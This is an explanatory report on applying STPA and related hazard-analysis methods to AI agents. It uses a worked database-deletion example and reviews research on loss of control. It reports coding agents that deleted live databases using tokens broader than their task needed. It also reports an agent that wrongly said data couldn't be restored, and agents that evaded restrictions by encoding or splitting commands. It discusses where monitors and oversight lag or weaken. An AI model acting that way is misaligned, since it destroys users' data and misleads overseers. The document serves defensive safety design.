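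Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe one outage in more detail. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. Reducing a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. In 2021 the rightsizer received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's actual use. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

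The rightsizer did what its designers intended with the number it received. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into calculating new quotas but knew much less about the feedback used in the calculation. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before any loss occurred, long enough to have fixed the problem. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that the wrong-feedback scenario quickly stood out when they analysed the rightsizer. They don't say whether they did the analysis before the outage, and the scenario is much easier to spot afterwards.

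They also report that STPA has uncovered hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems before those scenarios caused outages, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. This is useful testimony from people who had to fix the problems, but it again lacks a comparison group.

The method takes time to learn. Google showed its engineers examples such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software shut down its engines 40 metres above the ground. The engineers found the examples interesting but didn't see how they applied to pure software. Google concluded that people need considerable study, followed by guidance from someone with experience, and it decided to begin by teaching only the control structure.

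Even a capable team can get poor results from STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that spent several years applying the method to an information system where errors have serious consequences. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project was not producing what its sponsors expected. An audit against SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out STPA's tasks and deliverables, found clear gaps in how the team applied the method.

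The gaps may well explain the disappointing results. But if people always blame disappointing results on the method's users, no result can count against the method. A written standard allows a fairer test, because before anyone knows what the analysis will find, an outsider can use the standard to judge whether the team has followed the method.

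## How does the analysis show that a permitted action is unsafe in context?

The gate in the database example checks the age of a snapshot and the time since anyone last read a table, but safety depends on whether somebody still needs the data and whether another copy exists. An analyst using STPA can find this mismatch without running the system.

The analysis starts with a loss. In this case, the accounts department can't produce its tax records when it has to. The hazard, labelled H-1, is that data somebody still needs has no restorable copy.

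### The parts of an unsafe control action

The *STPA Handbook* divides an unsafe control action into five parts. The parts for the agent's second deletion are listed below, where "drop" means to delete a database table.

| Part | In the database example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The agent |
| Type | Gives the command |
| Control action | Drop the tax table |
| Context | Somebody still needs the data, and no restorable snapshot exists |
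| Linked hazard | H-1 |

Thomas expressed this structure mathematically in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). He writes an unsafe control action as (SC, T, CA, Co), where SC is the source controller, T is the type ("provided" or "not provided"), CA is the control action and Co is the context. The context is a set of conditions, each assigning a value to a different variable, such as "restorable snapshot exists: no". A combination counts as an unsafe control action only if it can cause one of the hazards on the analysts' list.

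A controller can't avoid a dangerous context that it has no information about. Thomas concludes that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables that appear in its hazardous contexts. An analyst can apply the same test to a gate by checking whether its inputs include those variables, and the gate in the database example fails.

Thomas has only two types of unsafe control action where the handbook has four, so he deals with timing separately. Sometimes he adds columns for commands that come too early or too late. Where he can, he replaces the timing with a state. For example, he rewrites a space station's robotic arm capturing a vehicle "too early" as capturing it while its thrusters are on, which engineers can do something about. Similarly, "the agent drops the table before taking a snapshot" becomes "the agent drops the table while no snapshot exists". Because the new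 wording describes a state, a gate can check it by looking at the storage system instead of the trajectory.

### Listing every context

In Thomas's procedure, analysts choose a command, list the variables and their possible values, and write out every combination in a context table. They decide for each row whether giving the command would be hazardous, then go through the rows again to decide whether withholding it would be. A program can generate the rows, but engineers usually have to make these decisions because nobody has a complete model of the system early in a project. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise because the engineers only have to strike out the harmless rows, but that is true only if the list of variables is complete, and he acknowledges that the method relies on the analyst to supply them.

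Thomas takes the variables from the wording of the hazards. For automatic train doors, one hazard is that the doors open while the train is moving or away from a station, so the train's motion and position are variables. Another is that passengers can't get out in an emergency, so whether there is an emergency is a third variable. With two values each, the three variables give eight contexts. In one, the train is moving with a fire on board, and opening the doors could injure passengers while keeping them closed traps people inside. No rule for the doors resolves this, so Thomas suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage and having the train brake automatically.

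Thomas found a more serious conflict in his analysis of a nuclear power plant. Operators close one of the plant's valves to contain a leak, but closing it also cuts off one of the ways the reactor loses heat. He used four variables: whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the steam line leaks, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. Closing the valve is hazardous in 9 of the 16 resulting contexts, and leaving it open is hazardous in 14. Both are hazardous in the 7 contexts that combine a leak or rupture with inadequate cooling from the other systems.

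After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered those seven contexts. Existing controllers didn't take the other cooling systems into account, and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. Like the database gate, they used a rule that left out a variable that safety depends on. The valve example is better evidence for context tables than the train example, whose dangers are fairly obvious. But Thomas was assessing his own method on a simplified version of the plant, and he left the final decision about the valve to specialists.

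Thomas expresses the check for conflicts in logic. HP is true for a context if providing the command there causes a hazard, and HNP is true if not providing it does. R is true if the controller is required to give the command. A safe rule must satisfy

HP ⇒ not R, and HNP ⇒ R.

If HP and HNP are both true in some context, no rule can satisfy both conditions, and a program can flag the row for the engineers. The database agent would face such a conflict if the analysts added a second hazard, in which the disk fills up and the database stops accepting new entries. Keeping an unread table on a nearly full disk could then be hazardous, but so could dropping it if it is the only copy of something important. The engineers could address this conflict by adding a separate disk for snapshots, but not by improving the gate.

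Each yes/no variable doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten variables give 1,024. Thomas reports filling tables of hundreds of rows from a few rules, using a program that applies the rules and checks them for gaps and contradictions. A single rule fills the whole table for the drop command, so an analyst who already has that rule gains little from writing out the rows. The table is more useful when nobody has thought about some of the combinations, as may have happened with the valve.

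### Dropping the table

Three yes/no variables are enough for the drop command. The first two come from the wording of H-1. The third is whether the agent's information about snapshots is newer than the last snapshot deletion, which matters when a gate relies on that information instead of checking the snapshots directly. The last column of the table shows such a gate's decisions, assuming it also has reliable information about who needs the data.

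| Somebody needs the data | A restorable snapshot exists | The agent's information is newer than the last deletion | Dropping the table is hazardous | Gate that relies on the agent's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Permits |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Blocks needlessly |
| Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** | Blocks |
| Yes | No | No | **Yes** | Blocks |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Permits |
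| No | Yes | No | No | Permits |
| No | No | Yes | No | Permits |
| No | No | No | No | Permits |

The drop is hazardous in two of the eight contexts, those in which somebody needs the data and no restorable snapshot exists. A gate that relies on the agent's information has to block three. When that information is out of date, the gate can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, so it has to refuse both. (The table assumes that the agent's information was correct when it was gathered, that snapshots disappear only through deletion, and that nobody has taken a new one since.)

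The agent in the example is in the fourth row if it hasn't checked the snapshots since it deleted the last one. The original gate permits the drop there, as it does in all eight contexts when nobody has read the table for 30 days.

The age of the agent's information doesn't affect whether the drop is hazardous, so an analyst who wanted only a list of unsafe control actions could merge the two hazardous rows. Keeping age as a variable shows the disadvantage of second-hand information. The analyst can compare gates with other inputs in the same way, if each gate blocks both hazardous contexts and as few others as its inputs allow.

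| What the gate can read | Contexts it must block | Blocked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the data, and the current snapshots | 2 | 0 |
| Need for the data, and the agent's information | 3 | 1 |
| Need for the data only | 4 | 2 |
| The current snapshots only | 4 | 2 |
| The agent's information only | 6 | 4 |

These numbers count contexts and don't measure how often each one occurs. If a clean-up job deletes a snapshot every hour and the agent checks the list once a day, the agent's information is nearly always out of date. A gate that relied on that information would refuse almost every drop of a table that somebody needs, even when good snapshots exist. The obvious remedy is for the gate to query the storage system itself just before the drop.

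### Deleting snapshots, or failing to take one

The variables for the command to delete a snapshot are whether somebody needs the data, whether the live table is intact, and whether another restorable snapshot exists. The command is hazardous in only one of the eight contexts, when somebody needs the data, the table is gone or damaged, and there is no other snapshot. The tax table is still there when the agent deletes the 9-day-old snapshot, so the deletion is not an unsafe control action under H-1, and a gate with perfect information would permit it.

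The analysts also have to consider when it is dangerous for the agent not to take a snapshot. The omission is dangerous in one of the eight contexts, where somebody needs the data, no restorable snapshot exists and the agent is about to drop the table. The check on the drop also covers this omission, because the gate can block the drop until a snapshot exists.

### Why the order doesn't matter

The state is (t, s), where t is 1 if the table exists and s is 1 if the snapshot does. The example starts at (1, 1). If the agent deletes the snapshot first, the state becomes (1, 0), and dropping the table then changes it to (0, 0). If the agent drops the table first, the state becomes (0, 1), and deleting the snapshot then changes it to (0, 0). The records are lost either way. Dropping the table is unsafe only at (1, 0) and deleting the snapshot only at (0, 1), so the unsafe control action is whichever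 one comes second.

That answer depends on how the analysts define the hazard. STPA has analysts assume worst-case conditions, and with one copy left, a single disk failure would destroy the records. A cautious team might therefore define the hazard as having fewer than two copies. The first deletion would then be unsafe in either order, and the gate would stop the agent while both copies still existed. But the gate would also block the agent from dropping any table that somebody needs unless two good snapshots remained, which some companies would find too expensive.

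Two requests can also arrive together, such as when one agent asks to delete the snapshot while another asks to drop the table. The gate finds the table intact when it checks the first request and the snapshot intact when it checks the second. If it permits both before either has run, the records are lost, although each decision was correct when the gate made it. To prevent this, the gate has to wait for one deletion to finish before it checks another that affects the same data.

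### How the agent comes to give the command

The next step is to explain why the agent would drop the table in a hazardous context. Thomas derives the relevant false beliefs from the context table by changing one condition at a time in a hazardous row to a value that would make the command safe. For the drop, the false beliefs are that nobody needs the data and that a restorable snapshot exists. The opposite mistakes only make the agent keep a table it could have dropped. When information is missing, the agent should therefore assume that somebody needs the data and that no snapshot exists. Thomas likewise recommends that the train's door controller assume the train is not at a platform if the sensors send nothing.

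He notes that a program could derive these beliefs automatically, which might prevent errors like one in his own table. For doors that open on a moving train, the table lists the false belief that the train is moving, when the dangerous belief is that it has stopped. The mistake carries over into his list of scenarios, which omits a controller that believes a moving train has stopped.

In the database example, a full scenario could begin with an upgrade that makes the nightly backup job fail, and the warning about the failure never reaches anyone. The agent has a list of snapshots from before the failures and assumes that the job has added one every night since. It deletes the 9-day-old snapshot as surplus, then drops the tax table because it believes newer snapshots contain the same records.

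Whoever set the 7-day limit probably also assumed that the nightly backups were working. If they are, every snapshot older than 7 days has about seven newer ones, and deleting it is harmless. Once the backups stop, a snapshot's age doesn't indicate how many others exist. The gate then can't catch the agent's mistake, because its rule depends on the same assumption.

Something similar happened in January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, with no AI agent involved. Staff turned to the backups after data was accidentally removed from the main database server. During the recovery, GitLab (2017) reported that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably or had been set up in the first place. The company restored a six-hour-old copy. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the permanently lost changes affected roughly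 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments.

In a later account, Voss traces one of the backup failures to an upgrade of the database software. The backup script kept using an old export program that didn't work with the new version, and the script suppressed the error and wrote empty files. It was supposed to send an email after each failure, but an unrelated change to the company's email settings caused the receiving server to reject these messages for months. Nobody noticed, because staff would also have received no warnings if the backups had worked.

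GitLab's notes describe the online backup folder as empty, while Voss describes it as full of zero-byte files. The difference matters for the choice of variables, because a gate that counted backup files would have blocked a deletion in GitLab's version and allowed it in Voss's. Thomas warns that a variable's values must cover every possibility, such as a door being partly open. For a snapshot, it is easy to forget the value "exists but can't be restored".

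The hazard can also arise without a false belief. The agent might correctly ask for a snapshot, receive the reply that the job has started, and drop the table while the job fails. Context tables help analysts find such cases, but explaining them still takes knowledge of the particular system. Ten years after his thesis, in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) was still working to give loss scenarios a formal structure like the one for unsafe control actions, partly to make the results depend less on who does the analysis.

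### The safety constraints

The analysts now turn the unsafe control actions and their causes into constraints:

- The gate must not permit a drop unless nobody needs the data or a restorable snapshot exists.
- It must not permit the deletion of a snapshot unless nobody needs the data, the live table is intact, or another restorable snapshot exists.
- It must read these facts from the storage system when the request arrives, and treat a missing answer as the dangerous one.
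- It must not let two deletions that affect the same data run at once.
- The backup job must report every success, and staff must treat a missing report as a failure.
- Somebody must regularly restore a snapshot to prove that it works.

The first four rules apply to the gate, and the last two apply to the backup system and its staff. Without the last two, the gate could enforce its own rules correctly while relying on false information. Those two rules would also have exposed the failed backups days before the agent proposed any deletion.

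### When does a sequence reduce to a single check?

With these constraints, the gate can prevent the two-step loss without reading the trajectory. If at least one restorable copy of the records exists at the start, and the gate permits an action only if one will remain afterwards, no sequence of permitted actions can destroy the last copy. The current state contains everything about the past that matters to the decision, so the decision is the same whether the agent deleted the last snapshot a minute ago or a colleague deleted it in March.

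A multi-step hazard can always be reduced on paper to a check on a single action, because the variables can include the gate's own records, such as "the agent has read the salary spreadsheet". An analyst could even define the variable "this action would complete a harmful sequence", but nobody could carry out that check. The value of the analysis therefore depends on finding variables that somebody can name in advance and a program can read.

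In the database example, an analyst can find the relevant variables directly from the wording of the hazard. But the example is invented and its missing variable is easy to see, so it illustrates how the method works without showing how often analysts would find the right variable in a real system.

A real case from April 2026 was harder. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS sent one command that deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway containing both the live database and its backups. Although this hazard took only one step, a gate enforcing the first constraint on the list might have allowed the command, because a restorable backup existed until the command ran. The constraint has to require a snapshot that will survive the action, so the gate needs information about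 what the command will delete as well as about the current state.

Thomas has a technique that might have exposed the problem. He breaks a broad variable into the more detailed ones that determine it. In proton therapy for tumours, for example, the area irradiated depends on the patient's position and the beam's target, and the patient's position depends on the table's position. An analyst could break down "a restorable snapshot exists" by asking whether the file has any contents, whether it includes the latest changes, whether anyone still has the key to decrypt it, and where it is stored. Asking where it is stored would probably have led the analyst to the shared volume, but the technique doesn't require that question.

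Railway changed the system instead of the check, by making the agent's deletion reversible. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent had found a long-lived access token and used an older interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway's web dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo the same action, and the company has now extended this to the interface the agent used. It also recovered PocketOS's data. Such a delay protects against many deletions whose context nobody thought to analyse, if somebody notices in time. People notice within minutes when a live database disappears, but the accounts department opens its tax table only once a quarter, so it would probably notice a deletion weeks too late.

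The variables also have to be observable. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, point out that STPA assumes analysts can identify individual control actions and their contexts. They found this difficult for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, whose decisions are spread across a neural network. The actions of an agent that calls tools are easier to identify, because "drop table" is a separate command with a name. But the agent's beliefs are no easier to inspect, since a language model has no labelled memory cell for "a snapshot exists" that an engineer could read. This is a good reason to have the gate check the storage system for a snapshot rather than rely on the agent's report.

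Whether anyone will need the data is harder to observe than whether a snapshot of it exists. A storage system can list its snapshots, but it usually has no record that the accounts department will want a particular table in October. The 30-day limit was a poor substitute for this information when people use the data quarterly. Without better information, a gate can treat all data as needed and require a good snapshot before every drop. This uses only some extra storage at first. But the gate can then never permit deleting the last copy of anything, so snapshots pile up until somebody who understands the data decides which ones the company can do without.

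## What has the analysis found in systems that contain AI agents?

Researchers applying STPA to systems with AI agents have mostly found problems in the oversight around the agent, such as a stop command that comes too late or safeguards that weaken over months. They have found much less about pairs of harmless-looking commands, like the two deletions in the database example. The main analysis is in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper about an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent.

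The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from published safety policies, model documentation and laws. They assumed that it has reasonable safeguards. It logs and monitors the agent's sessions, runs at least some agents in sandboxes, and normally has a person review code before merging it into the shared codebase. The researchers wanted to know whether staff could still lose control, meaning that staff could no longer restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA much as the handbook describes, whereas Senczyszyn and colleagues had to reinterpret its steps for trained controllers, and Doshi and colleagues use it as a first step towards enforceable rules.

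### A stop command that comes too late

The control structure has three controllers. The safety and security team can kill a running agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The software engineer can also kill the agent, instruct it by chat and change its permissions. The agent is the third controller, because it writes code and runs shell commands that change the codebase.

Carlucci and colleagues checked seven commands against STPA's four types of unsafe control action and listed 22. In one, the safety team kills the agent after it has produced harmful output. The team gives the right command too late, even though every component may be working. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the team may have recognised the danger but needed approval to act. By the time the team acts, automated systems may have picked up the harmful code, and killing the agent doesn't remove it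 from them.

A stop prevents the harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_stop < t_harm,

where the left side is the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop, and t_harm is the time until the damage is irreversible. According to the public sources that Carlucci and colleagues used, human review comes roughly 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run 180 commands in that time. If the interaction itself lasts all day, its first commands are many hours old when a person looks at them. A per-action gate avoids this delay because the action waits for the verdict.

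The remedy that follows from the analysis is to slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up. For example, a company could refuse to merge code until the monitor has scored the session that produced it. This works for code that can wait in a queue, but not for a command that immediately changes a live database.

Stopping an agent too early can also do damage. Suppose an agent replaces a file by deleting the old version and then writing the new one. If someone stops the agent between the two steps, neither version exists. Carlucci and colleagues include such interruptions among their loss scenarios.

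### Steps that look harmless one at a time

For shell commands, Carlucci and colleagues list only two unsafe control actions: failing to run a command the task requires, and running one that goes beyond the task. They left the column for timing and order blank. In the database example, deleting old snapshots and deleting unread tables are both part of the agent's job, so the second deletion would match neither entry.

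STPA can cover this case, since a context can include earlier actions. Carlucci and colleagues say that a full analysis would produce more entries. They include a general scenario in which output that is safe in isolation creates a vulnerability when combined with the existing state of the system. Their table links this scenario to the agent failing to write code, but that link is probably a mistake.

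In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) call hazardous combinations of individually permitted actions "mosaic actions". In their example, an autonomous vehicle must not target civilians, but it could violate this policy by carrying out "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. They argue that engineers should treat agents as safety-critical industries treat people, by accepting that errors will happen and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm.

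The comparison matches twelve standard causes of human error to equivalents in an agent. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to having more context than the agent can process. During a long task, an overloaded agent may forget a safety instruction it received at the start.

Bellay and colleagues suggest having a second agent review plans for mosaic actions. They also suggest that an agent should consider the combined effect of all its planned actions, and what would happen if one of them failed. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. The SEAM benchmark gives some reason to doubt the second suggestion, because its last-minute check made only a small difference. However, Bellay and colleagues want the agent to consider the whole plan earlier, which might work better.

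Code review has the same weakness over a longer period, because it evaluates individual changes and not the combined effect of many. Carlucci and colleagues compiled a description of how their composite company is supposed to operate, then looked for gaps in it using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method designed for that purpose. They found about 50. Several concern access control, the list of permitted commands, automated security tests and the sandbox. Public documents describe what these four safeguards do but not who writes and updates their rules. Code review is the only check that comes after them.

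Suppose one change lets the agent write to a folder of reports, and a month later another makes a server run every script in that folder. A different reviewer approves each change, and each seems harmless on its own, but together they let the agent run code on the server. To catch this, somebody would have to review the agent's total access regularly, even when no one has proposed a change.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have someone in charge of these rules without saying so publicly. Their table gives the executive safety officer authority to restrict deployment, which weakens another of their findings, that the documents name someone who can expand the agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it.

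### How oversight weakens over time

Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study harm that arises from ordinary variation when no component has failed. They divide the work into functions and record what each one needs, what it produces and what regulates it. They then trace the combined effect, called resonance, of several functions varying at the same time, each within its acceptable range.

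Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. A developer assigns work, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to merge it, and a monitor reads the agent's sessions. In the background, one function provides computing infrastructure and another sets policies and permissions. The merge decision depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review policy and the monitor's risk score. But the monitor runs after a session ends, so its score may arrive after the code has been merged.

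They derived four patterns from this model. In the first, correlated control drift, staff gradually add exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the review rules stay the same even as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so several safeguards weaken at once. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes. Then 0.1³, or 0.1%, of dangerous changes get past all three. If each check loosens until it misses 20%, 0.8% get past all three, eight times as many. If the checks also come to share the same blind spots, the figure can approach 20%.

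In the second pattern, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly when the company upgrades its model, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old model.

In the third, codebase saturation, the agent writes code, tests and documentation, and then reads them as context for its next task. Over months, its own work becomes the standard for what people and programs treat as normal. If the agent habitually leaves out a security check, it may also leave that check out of its tests.

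In the fourth pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, and then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of examining it independently. This can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Anthropic removed the agent's prose from its classifier's input for a related reason, but a human reviewer normally receives the explanation along with the code.

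Drift and saturation are the closest of the four to a multi-step hazard. Each exception or merged file passes its own check, but as they accumulate, the safeguard stops working. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Tracking these would serve the same purpose as a refund counter for the customer-service agent.

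Some independent evidence fits the first pattern. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent-written code as they gained experience, and Anthropic found that many users had written very broad permission rules. Neither result shows several safeguards weakening together inside one company.

FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing official procedures. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other candidate patterns, one because it involved leaking data through side effects, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

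### How reliable are the lists of hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their hazards because they had no data on how often each might occur or how much damage it would do. They also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams from the same documents. A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers reviewed the models' output but warn that using models may have skewed the results and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

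Other researchers have measured how good such output is. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had two analysts who knew STPA judge a model's answers about a simple water heater. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that 64% of the answers contained useful information, and cites a later study in which about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that their own software was highly accurate when they tested it on STPA models built by engineers and researchers.

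These results measure the quality of the model's answers, not how many hazards it missed. To count missed hazards, researchers need a list of the hazards the model should have found. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses with published expert ones and found ChatGPT inadequate without expert intervention. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Both models failed to apply systems thinking or to build on their earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious problem in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

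A language model can easily produce a long list of possible hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model generated 1,159 hazards for less than $2, and the researchers merged them into 50 with its help. Some were useful, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others described missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard, and would not count as hazards under the handbook's definition. The researchers didn't check the list against problems that users had experienced.

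The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran five models on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. The software around each model creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, so the model can't skip any of the four types. But the model also proposes the controllers and commands, and the software creates no slot for any that the model leaves out.

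Agreement between two of these analyses is hard to measure. An early version of the tool compared identifiers and reported complete disagreement just because two models used different names for the same controllers. Comparing shared words worked better, but for most kinds of item the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when comparing meaning.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard was the tool emailing a report while its own checks still showed errors. They derived eight rules for how the tool should operate and drew up 21 for the analyses it writes. When two Claude models used the tool to analyse its own design, their combined output mentioned all eight operating rules and 18 of the other 21. A pair of GPT-4o models mentioned three of the operating rules and 12 of the others.

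Tetteh and colleagues claim that the Claude models recovered the rules from the tool's design alone, but the models' instructions already contained all 29. The instructions can't fully explain the result, since analyses of the emergency brake with the same instructions mentioned almost none of the eight. Over three runs, the GPT-4o pair mentioned more of the eight with no rules in its instructions (4.7 on average) than with all of them (3.0). These counts come from a keyword search, which agreed only modestly with a language model judge (kappa of 0.39). Tetteh and colleagues also report that the strongest set of rules produced full coverage in an earlier test, but not when they repeated it under controlled settings.

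Siddique worries that a model's list also limits what people look for. He argues that analysts spend most of their time checking the model's suggestions and doubt their own ideas when the model's list omits them. He assumes these effects multiply, so if three of them each left 80% of an analyst's ability to find new hazards, only about 51% would remain. This is a theory with estimated parameters, but it supports having analysts write their own list first and then ask a model what they have missed. Carlucci and colleagues had the model propose the STPA scenarios first, which is the order Siddique considers riskiest.

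### Predicted and observed hazards

None of these groups has tested its predictions against real agent trajectories. Carlucci and colleagues state that they haven't confirmed whether the hazards they identified occur in practice, and leave this to developers with access to operational data. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a related framework to an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent monitors chats for bomb threats. The paper reports that the framework was straightforward to apply, but this doesn't show that its results are accurate.

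Real events that resemble the predictions are easy to find. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which coding agents deleted live databases. The table pairs these cases and OpenAI's sandbox escape with the closest items in the June 2026 analysis by Carlucci and colleagues.

| Event | Closest item in the analysis | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: a Replit agent deletes a database during a code freeze and wrongly says that it can't be restored | A controller receives false feedback | Before the analysis |
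| February 2026: an agent deletes DataTalks.Club's database using an outdated state file | Feedback was accurate once but is now out of date | Before the analysis |
| April 2026: an agent deletes PocketOS's database with an access token broader than its task needed | The agent has more permissions than its task requires | Before the analysis |
| July 2026: OpenAI reports that its agent published a result, which others saw before staff withdrew it | Output spreads before a stop command arrives | Reported after the analysis |

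The first three events can't count as successful predictions because they had already happened. OpenAI's incident is a better match, although people rather than automated systems picked up the result, and the incident itself may have happened before June. The analysis has 35 general scenarios, so almost any accident will resemble one of them. The hazard that "safeguards do not match the actual capabilities" of the model, for example, could fit most failures of oversight. Some scenarios also describe known behaviour, such as an agent working around a restriction, which the analysis's sources had already reported agents doing by encoding commands or splitting them up.

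In all three database cases, the agent's instructions failed to prevent the deletion, and a backup or recovery system that the agent couldn't reach saved the data. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found that the environment had allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 of 22 incident reports. This fits the view that safety depends on the system around the agent, but it would be expected in incident reports anyway, because attempts that the environment blocks are much less likely to become incidents.

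A fair test of STPA would start with a published list of specific hazards. Independent reviewers would compare the list with later events, counting the predicted hazards that occurred and the events that nobody had predicted. They would do the same for a list written by experienced engineers who hadn't used STPA. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) could supply some of the events. Its 487 records distinguish actual harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. Published agent tests would be less useful, because Bouke found that none of 102 evaluations reported everything needed to trace an agent's attempts to their outcomes.

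Until somebody does this, a detailed analysis may inspire too much confidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed the model of a system is, the more likely people are to assume the system is safe if it passes the analysis.

A developer could test some of the predictions by Carlucci and colleagues without waiting for an accident. It could count how often code is merged before the monitor's score arrives. It could also plant known defects in agent-written code and show the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers. If those reviewers caught fewer defects than the rest, that would support the prediction that explanations make review less independent.

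## Which multi-step hazards does the analysis miss?

An analyst using STPA finds a multi-step hazard only if they think of the earlier step while examining the later one. In the database example, the analyst examining the command to drop the tax table has to ask whether a snapshot still exists. An analyst who doesn't ask can complete every stage of the procedure and see nothing wrong with deleting the snapshot or dropping the table.

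### Hazards that need two commands

Analysts can easily miss a hazard that depends on an earlier command because they examine commands one at a time, with a separate context table for each, as *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes. An earlier command affects a later command's table only by changing the value of one of its variables. If no variable records the change, the table doesn't show the hazard.

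*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) uses a language model to list unsafe control actions from a description of a system. To keep the reasoning manageable, it narrows the search further by following the effects of an unsafe control action along a single path and considering one affected component at a time. This method would miss a hazard that arises where two paths meet. The restriction comes from the paper's interpretation of STPA, and other analysts needn't adopt it.

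STPA has a category for commands that come in the wrong order. An analyst who applies it to "copy the customer files into the public folder" should ask what has to happen first, and would probably realise that somebody has to make the folder private. The category doesn't help with the two deletions, which destroy the records in either order.

Timing is also harder to define outside machinery. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that analysts can look for unsafe control actions in AI systems with little change to the method, but that "too early" and "too late" often depend more on the surrounding organisation than on technical timing. For example, an agent publishes a report too early if the legal department has not yet read it.

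Engineers have found ways to make timing easier to examine. In *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain*, Wijayratne (2024) describes flight tests at Boeing, where engineers valued STPA but found that working out the unsafe control actions "felt grueling" each time. They turned to generating these entries automatically and to timing diagrams, which plot several signals along one time axis. An analyst could see on such a diagram that the agent drops a table while the snapshot job is still running.

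In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) have analysts judge combinations of commands directly. They call a dangerous combination an "unsafe combination of control actions." Their work concerns teams of people and machines, such as crewed aircraft flying with drones.

Suppose two controllers, c₁ and c₂, can each give two commands, u₁ and u₂. Each controller either gives or doesn't give each command, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analysts list these in a table and ask in which contexts each combination would lead to a hazard. A second table, with eight rows, covers timing, such as c₁ starting u₁ before c₂ ends u₂.

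In the database example, u₁ could be dropping the tax table and u₂ deleting its last snapshot. The row for the single agent has c₁ giving both commands and c₂ giving neither. The row for two agents that share the work has each controller giving one command. The analysts reach both rows without having to remember the snapshot while thinking about the tax table.

But the number of combinations grows quickly. With n controllers and m commands each, there are 2^(nm) combinations, so five agents with two commands each have 1,024, and a single agent with 20 commands has over a million. In his 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin manages this growth with a partly automated algorithm based on abstraction, which means ignoring a distinction until it matters.

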